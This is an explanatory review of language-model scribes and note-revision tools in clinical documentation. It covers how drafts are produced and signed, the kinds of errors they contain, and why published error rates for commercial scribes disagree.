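# Clinician Review of Medical Notes Drafted or Revised by Language Models: Assistive and Autonomous Use

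## What clinical notes are for and where language models enter

A clinical note is the written account of a patient encounter or hospital stay in the medical record. Clinicians have traditionally typed their notes, dictated them, or had an assistant write them. Since about 2023, language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have done a growing share of the writing. They draft notes from recorded consultations, summarize hospital stays, and rewrite notes that a clinician has finished.

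Almost everywhere, language models produce drafts that a clinician still has to read, correct and sign. This review takes time, and people do it with varying care. Hospitals, software companies and regulators therefore have to decide whether a qualified person should always review machine-written text before it enters the record, or whether some of it could enter without review. The answer depends partly on who will use the note and for what purpose.

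### What a note contains and who relies on it

Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026) lists the standard sections of a clinical note, including the chief complaint (why the patient came), the history of the present illness, a review of systems (a run through symptoms in each part of the body), the assessment and the plan. Many clinicians use a more compact layout called SOAP, for subjective, objective, assessment and plan. For a patient with a cough, the subjective part holds what the patient reports, such as three days of coughing and no fever. The objective part holds what the clinician measured or observed, such as a normal temperature and clear lungs. The assessment is the clinician's judgement, here a viral infection, and the plan is rest, fluids and a return visit if breathing gets harder.

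The layout matters for software that works from audio. Patients say most of the subjective part aloud. A physical examination is largely silent unless the clinician speaks the findings. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), called doing so "a little weird if you have never done that before" in Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026). The clinician may not have said the assessment aloud by the time the patient leaves, particularly if it includes a possibility the clinician did not want to raise yet.

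The next clinician to see the patient reads the note to find out what a colleague prescribed and whether a symptom is new. Patients read their own notes through online portals. Billing staff turn the note into codes for payment. In the United States, the physician is responsible for those codes, and health care attorney Dan Silverboard told Medical Economics that physicians personally attest to the accuracy of every one. In a malpractice case, the note may be the best evidence of what happened during the visit. Software also uses notes. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) list procedure-code suggestions and retrieval of earlier notes among current product features in *For the record*, a review covering dentistry and wider healthcare. They expect automatic "since last visit" summaries to follow. Software can then copy an error from a note into documents whose readers know nothing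 about the original visit.

These readers are not all harmed by the same mistakes. A wrong dose endangers the patient at the next appointment. A record of ten minutes of counselling that never took place may cause no medical harm but still support a false claim for payment.

Writing a note can also help the clinician think. Wachter recalled that typing a note used to remind him of questions he had forgotten to ask, and Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) say more generally in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* that taking notes supports clinical reasoning. A clinician who only reads a finished draft may lose some of this benefit. But the alternative to a machine draft is a note written unaided, and those notes often leave things out. O'Kane and colleagues cite nursing research in which 50.5% of the patient problems and 20.8% of the interventions that staff discussed aloud were never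 recorded.

### Drafting and signing before language models

Clinicians signed notes typed by other people long before language models were involved. With dictation, the doctor speaks into a recorder, a transcriptionist types up the recording, and the doctor reads and signs the result. Speech-recognition software later took over much of the typing. A human scribe, in the room or listening remotely, writes the note during the visit, and the clinician signs it.

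A Dictaphone records only what the doctor chooses to say into it, so the doctor has already decided what belongs in the note. A language model selects the note's content from the whole conversation, and O'Kane and colleagues point out that selection takes a kind of judgement that transcription does not. One British general practitioner (GP), answering a survey reported in *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026), saw no need to ask patients' consent for an AI scribe because it was no different from a Dictaphone. That comparison is fair only as far as the signature goes. A human scribe is a closer precedent because scribes also select what to record, though they can ask what the doctor meant.

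Human scribes never became universal, and cost is one likely reason. Some physicians interviewed for *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting* also said that training scribes took substantial time and effort. Clinicians spend up to half of a shift at a computer and up to half of that time on documentation, according to *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents*.

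### Three kinds of tool

An ambient scribe records the consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft a note. Most products now produce more than the note. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation from England, mentions patient letters, referrals and discharge letters, and American products commonly suggest billing codes.

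Summarisers and message drafters start from text that is already in the system. A summariser condenses the notes and results from a hospital stay, or from years of appointments, into a few paragraphs for the next reader. When a patient sends a question through the portal, a message drafter proposes a reply for the clinician to send.

Note revision changes a finished note, for example by correcting the spelling, expanding abbreviations or reordering paragraphs. It need not be a separate product. O'Kane and colleagues list editing and amending previous notes among the tasks dental scribes can already do.

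The reviewer's job differs considerably across the three uses. A reviewer can compare a revised note with the original word for word. The source for a summary is in the record, though it may run to hundreds of pages. With a scribe, the source is a conversation, which may soon remain only in the participants' memories.

Some clinicians also use these tools for more than documentation. Of 216 current scribe users who described their use to Derksen and colleagues, 20 mentioned help with clinical decisions, such as interpreting symptoms or suggesting alternative diagnoses. A scribe used this way functions as clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians alerts, predictions or recommendations about a patient.

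### One visit, from recording to signature

In a fifteen-minute appointment, for example, a GP who uses an ambient scribe asks the patient's permission and starts the program. O'Kane and colleagues describe a comparison of products in which signing in and launching took between four and seven steps. A microphone picks up the conversation, and speech-recognition software converts it into a transcript that marks who was speaking.

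Speech recognisers often mishear or drop sounds like "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can be a patient's entire answer to a question about chest pain. More serious errors also occur, as in a test on dictated orthodontic records where an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day was transcribed as at least ten minutes.

The language model then receives the transcript, usually with a template that sets the headings, and in some products with parts of the patient's existing record. It drops the small talk, groups related remarks from different points in the conversation and writes the note, which takes about a minute for a fifteen-minute visit. In *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, Kuhn (2026) stresses that the note is not a direct record of the encounter, because sound has been converted into data, data into text, and text into a document. Errors from any of these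 steps can be hard to notice when the final note reads fluently.

The GP then verifies the draft by reading it and comparing it with her memory of the visit, the transcript, the audio or the record. She corrects what is wrong, adds what the microphone could not pick up, and signs. Sign-off, which hospitals also call authentication, makes the draft part of the record. If her scribe connects to the practice's record system, the text goes straight in; otherwise she copies and pastes it. Only 55% of the current users in the survey by Derksen and colleagues had an integrated scribe.

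Products differ in what they do with the recording. O'Kane and colleagues describe automatic deletion as preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but it also destroys the best evidence for checking the note later.

### How widely clinicians use these tools

Adoption figures range from 14% to 100%, mostly because researchers count different things. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, notes that studies do not share a definition of "adoption".

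All 43 health systems in a survey led by Duke Health reported some adoption activity with ambient notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of 2,784 US hospitals using record software from Epic, the country's largest vendor, had adopted an ambient tool by June 2025. A hospital counted as an adopter if its parent health system had installed a tool or was still installing one, so some of these hospitals may not have had a working tool.

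Individual clinicians are further behind. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February, found that 28% of 1,342 physicians used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. In an overlapping category, 30% used it for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Another 28% used AI to summarise charts, up from 12% in 2024, and 19% used it to draft replies to patients. Vaidya's *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (2026) reports a November 2026 Doximity survey in which more than half of physicians used AI daily, but that figure covers all uses of AI, including literature searches.

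Some organisations are well above these averages. About 70% of UCSF's physicians use a scribe. At Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, 7,260 physicians used one in more than 2.5 million encounters over the 14 months to December 2024. Derksen and colleagues cite an analysis in which the top 30% of users there accounted for 90% of use.

Two British surveys from 2025 gave very different estimates of how many GPs use a scribe. Blease and colleagues found in August that 14% of 1,003 GPs were using one. Derksen and colleagues found in September and October that 40% of 598 GPs were using one and another 23% had tried one and stopped. Use cannot plausibly have almost tripled in a month. The August survey recruited through a professional network for doctors, while the autumn survey recruited through a market research company that paid respondents. Nearly three quarters of the autumn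 respondents were under 45. Neither sample was random, so neither percentage is a safe estimate for British GPs as a whole. Current users in the autumn survey ran the scribe in only 60% of consultations on average.

### From assistive to autonomous use

The use of a language model is assistive when a qualified person must check and approve the text before anyone relies on it, and autonomous when the text enters the record without a person checking that particular note. Other workable arrangements fall in between, and four positions cover most of the range.

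| Position | What happens to the text | When a person checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions in the editor | The clinician writes; the model proposes wording or corrections | At each change, before accepting it |
| Draft for signature | The model writes or rewrites the whole note, which waits for approval | Before filing, every note |
| File first, review later | The note enters the record at once | Afterwards, either every note or a sample |
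| File without review | The note enters the record at once | Never, unless a later reader spots a fault |

Language models are currently used almost entirely to draft notes for clinicians to sign. The 57 studies reviewed by O'Kane and colleagues present AI-generated notes as drafts. In *AI Scribes in Health Care*, Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025) judged that health care organisations had moved firmly into the second of three stages described by the informatics researcher Enrico Coiera and colleagues. In the first stage, humans lead documentation with aids such as dictation and templates. In the second, mixed stage, AI helps turn conversations into summaries. In the third, computer-led stage, the software requests human input only in exceptional cases.

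Coiera's computer-led stage requires a way to pick out the exceptions. Wachter has suggested a signal on each note, green when the system is certain and yellow when it could not make out a word or found a contradiction. Under his proposal, a physician still reads every note and uses the colours to decide where to read closely. A hospital could instead use the signal to decide which notes a physician sees at all, but then no physician would review a note wrongly marked green.

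Notes can be filed before review under two different policies. In one, a clinician reviews every note by the next morning, and the risk is that a nurse, a pharmacist or the patient acts on a mistake before then. In the other, reviewers check one note in twenty. This shows them how often the software makes mistakes but does not protect the other nineteen patients from mistakes in their own notes, so regardless of how the policy is labeled, the use is autonomous for those patients.

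The line between assistive and autonomous use also blurs when physicians sign drafts without reading them. Medical Economics reports that UCSF's software doesn't check whether physicians have opened a note to read it before they sign, and Silverboard names approval without verification as one of the key legal risks. A doctor who signs unread drafts has in effect chosen to file without review, even though the record shows a signature on every note. A fair comparison has to measure autonomous filing against the review that clinicians actually do.

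### Who can verify a draft

Assistive use calls for a "qualified person", usually the clinician who treated the patient. Only that clinician knows what the examination found if the findings went unspoken, or why one diagnosis seemed likelier than another. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh, whose review Medical Economics covered, note that a scribe also misses gestures, facial expressions, and silences, which can signal hesitation and do not appear in a transcript. The treating clinician saw and heard these, but will remember less if the day's drafts wait until evening. Most of the scribe users in the survey by Blease and colleagues saw more than 20 patients a day, and the Edinburgh researchers found anecdotal reports of clinicians who did not recognise their own notes.

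A second clinician has the same medical training as the treating doctor but no memory of the visit. The second clinician can spot an implausible dose or a plan that does not fit the diagnosis, and can use the transcript to confirm what the patient said. But if the draft reads "lungs clear" and nobody mentioned lungs, the second clinician cannot tell without asking whether the treating doctor listened to the chest in silence and added the finding afterwards, or the model made it up.

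A trained scribe could compare the draft with the recording line by line, probably more patiently than a doctor would, and catch a misheard number or a missing symptom. Deciding which omissions matter is harder without clinical training. Some services already put a human scribe between the software and the physician. O'Kane and colleagues cite one where adopting this hybrid was associated with a 12.1% rise in work relative value units, an American measure of physicians' billable work. That figure doesn't show whether the notes were more accurate.

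The law limits who may sign a note, but who can usefully check it depends on whether the recording still exists. A colleague or remote scribe who has the audio can compare the draft with what was said during the visit. If the system deletes the audio and transcript after producing the note, they can judge only whether the draft is internally consistent and fits the rest of the record, and a fluently worded mistake will usually pass both tests.

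## How a language model revises a note that already exists

A request for a language model to tidy a finished note usually covers more than spelling. Correcting "wreight" to "weight" hardly seems to need a doctor's approval, but some of the other changes can alter what the next reader learns from the note.

Software can use a language model to revise a note in two ways. It can send the model the whole note and get back a complete new one. The model then generates every word, including the sentences that needed no change, and can alter a number or add or drop a "not" in one of them. Or the software can ask for a list of replacements and apply them to the original, which leaves the rest of the text exactly as it was.

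*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this kind of damage outside medicine. It tested 19 models on editing jobs in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. Each job came with an instruction to undo it, such as splitting a ledger by category and then merging it again, so a perfect editor would end with the original file. The three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had lost or damaged an average of 3% to 6% of the content after two edits, and about a quarter after twenty. These jobs are much harder than fixing a doctor's spelling, and stronger models have appeared since, so the percentages don't transfer to clinical notes. The pattern of damage is more relevant, with few but severe errors in documents that otherwise looked fine.

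### What each kind of edit can change

In *Standardizing Physician Notes Improves Accuracy of Clinical Concept Extraction Without Information Loss*, Hier, Carrithers and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o four rules that cover most of what a model does when it revises a note. The model had to correct spelling and grammar while preserving the meaning, expand abbreviations (keeping common ones in parentheses), replace non-standard terms with standard ones, and sort the content under seven headings from History to Plan.

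Spelling correction is safe when a misspelled word has only one plausible reading. "Schizphernia", one of the errors GPT-4o fixed, can only be schizophrenia. Drug names are riskier because a typo could be a misspelling of either of two drugs, such as hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and hydroxyzine, which treats itching. Changing punctuation can be just as risky. "No fever, cough 3 days" probably describes a patient who has been coughing for three days. If a model changes it to "No fever or cough for three days", it improves the English but removes the main symptom.

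Expanding abbreviations helps because people misread them. *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning* cites figures from Malaysia in which 9% to 12% of physicians had made wrong diagnoses and given wrong treatment after misinterpreting an abbreviation. It gives the example of MR, which can stand for "mister", mitral regurgitation (a leaking heart valve) or a modified-release drug. The neighbouring words usually settle the meaning. When they don't, the model may choose the wrong expansion, which hides the ambiguity that might have led a reader to stop and ask.

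Some standard terms, such as "myocardial infarction" for "heart attack", mean the same as the words they replace, but others add an interpretation. GPT-4o changed "feeling blue" to "symptoms of depression", which replaces the patient's words with a clinical category. *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice* (Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg, 2025) quotes an occupational therapist whose tool changed a statement that a child was anxious to say that the child has anxiety. The therapist had described how the child was that day, but the new wording sounds like a diagnosis.

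Reordering a note can separate a statement from the time it refers to or the person who made it. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, found a blood pressure from the emergency department presented as the discharge reading and an earlier pulse as the most recent. In the study by Kupferschmidt and colleagues, therapists saw parents' reports turned into the therapist's own observations, and family updates moved into the plan. A mother's remark that she had stopped a medicine could be read there as an instruction to stop it.

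A model may condense a note without being asked to, and condensing loses facts. Liu, Soni and Nguyen had three small open models rewrite 4.6 million hospital notes, using a prompt that asked for a paraphrase in high-quality clinical English and didn't mention length. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 to check 25 notes fact by fact. The original notes supported about 90% of the statements in Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites, but the rewrites kept only 59% of the original facts, and only 31% for the five notes longer than 2,000 words. Mistral 7B kept 81% overall and 72% for the long notes.

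Feeding Llama the long notes in pieces of about 150 words raised the surviving share to 79% but lowered the supported share to 87%, because the model sometimes made up context when the real context was in another piece. These models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the rates are probably out of date. The trade-off is still relevant to hospitals that run small models on their own computers for privacy.

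Words that express doubt are especially easy to lose, since a sentence reads more smoothly without them. In one rewrite, an MRI scan "confirmed" a stroke that was described as likely in the original. In another, "states that he is asymptomatic" became "asymptomatic" for a patient with low blood sugar, although the note showed symptoms.

### One line revised three ways

Suppose a neurologist has typed: "MS change x2d, poss UTI. MRI: periventricular lesion, cannot exclude demyelination."

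UTI stands for urinary tract infection. Demyelination is damage to the insulation around nerve fibres and is typical of multiple sclerosis. According to Hier and colleagues, "MS" can mean either multiple sclerosis or mental status. If the neurologist meant mental status, the patient has been confused for two days, perhaps because of the infection. If she meant multiple sclerosis, the patient may be having a relapse.

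| Revision | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | MS (mental status or multiple sclerosis? author to confirm) change for 2 days, possible urinary tract infection. MRI: periventricular lesion, cannot exclude demyelination. | Clear abbreviations expanded, the unclear one queried, both doubts kept |
| Unsafe: a guess at "MS" | Multiple sclerosis relapse for 2 days, possible urinary tract infection. MRI: periventricular lesion, cannot exclude demyelination. | The confusion, if that was the meaning, has disappeared, and the patient has acquired a chronic disease |
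| Unsafe: lost doubt | Mental status change for 2 days due to urinary tract infection. MRI: demyelinating lesion. | A possible infection has become the cause, and a finding nobody could exclude has become a fact |

The guess could quickly harm this patient, who may have an untreated infection, because doctors often treat multiple sclerosis relapses with high-dose steroids, which suppress the immune system. The guess is still reasonable, since "MS" usually means multiple sclerosis in a neurology clinic when it appears next to a sentence about demyelination. A model that always picks the likelier expansion will be right for most patients but wrong for a confused patient like this one.

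The revision that drops the doubt is unsafe even if it expands "MS" correctly. A colleague who reads "due to urinary tract infection" may not order the urine test that would have shown there was no infection. A reviser can safely expand "MS" when the rest of the note makes its meaning clear, for instance if the examination records that the patient did not know the date.

### The study of 1,618 neurology notes

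Hier and colleagues started with 21,028 notes from 2016 to 2022 from a clinic at the University of Illinois. They kept physicians' outpatient notes of at least 2,000 characters, mostly about patients with multiple sclerosis. On average, GPT-4o expanded 12.6 abbreviations per note, corrected 4.9 grammatical errors and 3.3 spelling errors, and replaced 3.1 non-standard terms. The model listed its own changes to each note, so these averages probably leave out any changes it didn't list.

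The researchers manually compared 100 randomly selected notes with their revisions to look for lost or invented content. They found no clinically significant omissions and no hallucinations.

The researchers also tested whether the revised notes were easier for other software to use. They ran doc2hpo, a program that searches text for phrases matching the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of signs and symptoms, on the original and revised notes. They then compared the terms it found with a reference list and scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of the terms found that are on the reference list) and recall (the share of the reference list that the program found).

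F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the list has ten terms and the program returns twelve, of which six are correct, precision is 0.50, recall is 0.60 and F1 is about 0.55. A program can't get a high F1 by returning every possible term, or by returning only the one term most likely to be correct.

Revision raised F1 from 0.40 to 0.61. Recall rose only from 0.61 to 0.68, so most of the gain must have come from precision, which we can calculate from F1 and recall as roughly 0.30 before revision and 0.55 after.

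The reference list is the weak point of this result because GPT-4 picked the phrases that counted as correct and a model from the same family rewrote the notes. Some of the gain may only show that the two models tend to use the same vocabulary. If both misread "MS" in the same way, the score would not show it. Hier and colleagues argue that precision and recall could not both have risen if GPT-4o had added false terms or dropped relevant information, but the score covers only signs and symptoms, so a revised note could lose a dose, a date or the word "possible" and score just as well.

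The hand comparison is therefore the better evidence that the revisions were faithful, though it covered only 100 notes. If a random sample of 100 contains no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). A 3% rate would still mean that nearly 50 of the 1,618 notes had a significant error. This limit also assumes that the reviewers would have spotted every error. If they would have spotted only half, it rises to about 6%.

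A sample of this size can easily miss rare problems. If a dangerous abbreviation occurs in one note in 500, there is an 82% chance that none of the 100 sampled notes contains it. A good result for one clinic's notes and one version of GPT-4o is also weak evidence about cardiology notes, or about the model that replaces that version.

### Text for software and text for the record

These risks matter less if nobody uses the revised text to treat patients. A researcher counting symptoms across thousands of notes can tolerate some wrong expansions and can check the original when a result looks odd. For that purpose, changing "feeling blue" to "symptoms of depression" is helpful because it lets a search find the patient. In the medical record, the same change removes the patient's own words, and the patient may read the new version through the portal.

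Newer models have also weakened the case for cleaning notes so that software can read them. Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, gave 100 unedited physician notes to GPT-5.2 and asked which of 17 kinds of symptom or sign each patient had. Its average F1 was 0.80, close to that of the human annotators and well ahead of doc2hpo. The task was simpler than matching exact terms, so the score isn't comparable with the 0.61 from 2025. GPT-5.2 sometimes overlooked a negation or treated an old symptom as current. Even so, a hospital that wants searchable data can now leave the physician's note unchanged and store the extracted findings separately.

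### When clinicians write more so that the model has less to do

Revising a note is close to drafting one when the original is only a few jottings. Kupferschmidt and colleagues studied this at KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario, where ten occupational therapists tried two tools for turning their scratch notes into formal SOAP notes. The therapists used Microsoft's Copilot for three weeks and then, for another three, a version of Llama 3 8B that the technical team had trained on the centre's past notes. The researchers held 30 interviews with 20 clinicians, half of whom had taken part in the trial.

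Some therapists wrote their scratch notes in full sentences, others used symbols, and some relied on memory alone. Many did not trust the tools with brief jottings, partly because they feared that the model would invent the rest. So they typed up and submitted a nearly finished SOAP note, which made the model, in the researchers' words, "a formatting assistant". Because the therapists had already done the writing, the tools saved much less time than hoped. One therapist said that they had bypassed the tool for perhaps 50% to 75% of notes.

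The tools made mistakes even when formatting notes. One therapist found text under the wrong headings, and another found that both models had deleted the recommendations. We can't tell from the interviews how often this happened, and neither tool is representative of those available in late 2026. But even a better model can't reconstruct a session from three words about it, a problem the therapists had identified. Anything else in the note has to come from the therapist or from the model's guesses.

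Writing fuller input had an advantage the therapists weren't looking for. Clinicians at the centre usually don't save their scratch notes, so a typed, nearly complete version gives a checker something to compare with the output.

### How errors reach later readers and models

A revised note becomes source material for the next clinician and, increasingly, for the next model. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, November 2026) tested what happens when a model summarises a record that another model has already added to. The researchers used 300 hospital admissions from a database that predates language models, so they could control exactly what machine-written text each record contained. The summarising model wrote the account of the hospital stay that goes into a discharge summary, and the researchers compared it with the clinician's.

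In one part of the experiment, they lengthened the records by inserting machine-written summaries of the earlier notes until the summaries made up between 5% and 50% of the record. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of text copied from earlier notes, or of standard boilerplate. For all seven reading models, the final accounts were slightly worse with the machine summaries than with the copied text. When the summaries filled half the record, the main model's accuracy rating was 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with copied text. That difference is about half the run-to-run variation in the quality of a single summary, so no one would notice it in an individual patient's record.

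The study's most useful evidence on note revision comes from its neutral-rephrase control, in which a model reworded the copied notes under instructions to keep every finding and its degree of certainty. The reworded notes had almost no effect. They changed a measure of word overlap with the clinician's account by 0.07 percentage points or less, while machine summaries lowered it by a further 0.28 to 0.92 points. The harm therefore came from what the summaries selected and repeated rather than from machine phrasing. This is reassuring about careful rewording, although a score for a whole summary would barely change if one dose were wrong.

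The other part of the experiment tested what the researchers call diagnostic overcall, in which software adds an unsupported diagnosis as a possibility. In their example, a clinician writes that a cancer's return is "unlikely" only because the patient keeps asking about it. A model can take this to mean that the clinician is actively considering a recurrence. To measure the effect, the researchers reworded one passage in each record, then made a second copy that added a tentative diagnosis found nowhere else in the record.

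The main reading model repeated the added diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when that diagnosis commonly accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. The other models' rates ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The models had instructions to preserve doubt, and they almost always kept the diagnosis as "possible" and hardly ever changed it to "confirmed". They were following a record that was already wrong, and the two models with the highest accuracy ratings repeated the most added diagnoses.

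Ratings of overall quality barely changed, so a hospital that monitored only those ratings would have missed the problem. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged that 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of them had reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those seven were likely to prompt unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. These judgments come from one clinician and a very small sample. Because the researchers planted the diagnoses themselves, the experiment shows that such errors can carry over into a summary but not how often real products introduce them.

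Models can also lose details when they revise the same text repeatedly. In the million-note study, Liu, Soni and Nguyen had models rewrite their own output five times. Software could still use the rewritten notes to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days about as well as before. But it became less accurate at assigning diagnosis codes, which depends on details, as the rewriting went on.

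### What a comparison with the original reveals

A language model that receives only the note can't check whether the note is accurate. If the physician typed "left" for "right", or copied last year's medication list without checking it, a faithful revision will repeat the error. The model can point out a contradiction, such as a left knee in the history and a right knee in the plan, but it can't tell which is correct.

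Reviewing a revised note means checking both that the original was right and that the revision kept its meaning. The first check requires knowledge of the visit or a recording of it. The second requires only the two texts, so a colleague who never met the patient can see that "possible" was deleted or that "MS" became "multiple sclerosis relapse". A side-by-side view with insertions and deletions marked makes this second check much faster.

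The view of changes has to be selective to be of much use. The averages reported by Hier and colleagues add up to about 24 changes per note. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would face nearly 500 marked changes, most of them trivial, and would soon stop reading them. Simple software could accept corrections to ordinary words and highlight any change to a number, a drug name, a negation, a side of the body or an expression of doubt. Many comparison tools show a moved paragraph as one large deletion and one large insertion, which makes a changed word inside it hard to see. The software can avoid this by moving the text first, confirming that every sentence is still there, and only then editing the wording.

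All of this depends on keeping the clinician's original wording. If the software overwrites it, a later doctor who doubts the "multiple sclerosis relapse" cannot find out that the neurologist typed only "MS change".

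## How often drafts are wrong and why published rates disagree

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of such summaries. Some of the models were better than others, but researchers also count errors differently. Some report errors per sentence and others per note, and a reviewer who flags only indefensible mistakes will find far fewer than one who flags anything worth correcting.

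### Six kinds of error

A hallucination is a statement in the draft that nothing in the source supports. An omission is a relevant fact in the source that the draft leaves out. Other errors misreport something a person actually said. The draft may attribute it to the wrong person, reverse a negation, or state something uncertain as fact. It may also record that a plan was carried out when the doctor had retracted it.

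In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found examples of all six in drafts that three commercial scribes wrote in the summer of 2026.

| Error | In the consultation | In the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A patient with chest pain gives an inaudible answer to a question about allergies | An aspirin allergy |
| Omission | The doctor tells the patient that the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis | Advice, but no diagnosis |
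| Misattribution | The patient's maternal grandmother had breast cancer | The patient's mother had breast cancer |
| Reversed negation | The patient reports inflamed knees, and the doctor finds swelling and redness | The patient denies swelling and redness |
| Hardened uncertainty | The doctor discusses a choice between two antibiotics | Prescriptions for both |
| Retracted plan recorded as done | The doctor proposes a thumb spica (a splint), then switches to a wrist brace | "Thumb spica applied" |

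The false aspirin allergy is dangerous because doctors give aspirin early when they suspect a heart attack, and an allergy on the record could stop them. The missing diagnosis is harder to notice, since nothing on the page looks wrong. Searching the transcript for a phrase is a poor check and would have missed the splint error, because the doctor did say "thumb spica" but immediately retracted it.

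Some errors don't fit into one class. After telephone consultations, two of the scribes recorded what patients had described as the findings of a physical examination that never took place. A patient who described a rash may well have had one, so one auditor might call this text under the wrong heading, while another might call it a hallucination.

### A census of three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues put the same 142 consultations through the three products, which they call Scribes A, B and C, and collected 565 notes. None of the consultations involved real patients. In 57 of them, British clinicians saw actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the remaining 40, and in 30 of those they planted details that scribes tend to get wrong.

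Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of fault and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 candidate errors, and the researchers kept the 5,898 that it rated medium or high in importance.

Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then tried to refute each of these candidates using the full note and transcript. They were instructed to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to, such as the draft following a normal convention of note-writing, making a justified clinical inference, or being wrong in a way that didn't matter clinically. They agreed on keeping 423 candidates and rejecting 4,663. They disagreed on the other 812, and a third model, GPT-5.4, upheld 195 of those. That left 618 verified errors, about a tenth of the candidates.

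Several searches could find the same error, so the 618 correspond to about 265 distinct errors. Double counting doesn't affect the main result because it counts notes with at least one verified error. There were 177 such notes out of 565, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

The rate was 21.3% for Scribe A, 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking the products on these figures, partly because Scribe A received written transcripts while the other two had to recognise speech from replayed audio. The rate also varied with the material, at 43.4% for the British consultations and 13.5% for ten scenarios whose author did not know about the traps. The 31.3% average therefore depends on the mixture of material the researchers chose, and a clinic with different patients could get a very different figure.

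None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which made some errors more likely. When a name was inaudible or nobody mentioned the patient's sex, the scribes often made one up. One draft named the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Drafts also turned "yesterday" into a specific calendar date. If we set aside invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes still have at least one error. That figure is only a rough guide to scribes connected to a record, because the record might also prevent other errors, such as wrong medication lists, or introduce new ones if it is out of date.

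The largest group of errors, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medicines. One draft recorded half the dose of paracetamol that the doctor had specified. Another listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned, for a patient who took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps. In another 53 errors, the draft left out a diagnosis that the doctor had stated. All 53 came from Scribe A and occurred with both note templates the researchers used, so the product's format is probably the cause.

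Claude Opus 5 graded 476 of the errors (77%) as critical, meaning that they could plausibly change what a clinician does or endanger the patient. The earlier steps had already removed most of the trivial errors, so this percentage doesn't show that most scribe errors are critical.

Two clinicians checked samples without knowing which candidate errors the panel of models had accepted. A physician among the authors upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12, so probably few of the 618 are false alarms. The samples also included 13 candidates that the panel had rated as important but rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. They accepted 45 of the 46 items overall, so they may have been inclined to agree with any error they were shown. The checks can't rule this out because the samples included no deliberately false items.

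Fox and colleagues have a commercial interest in the subject. They work at Composo, where Fox is chief executive. Composo sells tools for evaluating AI software and counts healthcare among its markets, according to Maginative's *Composo Secures $2M to Help Enterprises Evaluate AI Applications*. It benefits if buyers believe that scribes make many mistakes and that vendors' own figures are hard to trust. Fox and colleagues used none of Composo's products in the measurements. They published their prompts, the models' verdicts and the transcript evidence for every error, but not the notes or the scribes' names. Outsiders can therefore rerun the method on other products but can't check the figures for the three scribes tested.

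### How one instruction changed the count

Fox and colleagues also measured how much the result depended on the panel's strictness. They had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes again, changing only the instruction. The original, strict instruction was to reject a candidate whenever the model was uncertain. The lenient one was to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the fault corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

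| Reviewer and instruction | Share of candidates verified | Share of notes with a verified error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction raised the share of candidates verified from 9.3% to 79.0%. It reversed 902 rejections and no acceptances. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude did. A buyer told that 28% of one scribe's notes and 55% of another's contain errors could therefore be comparing equally good products that had different reviewers.

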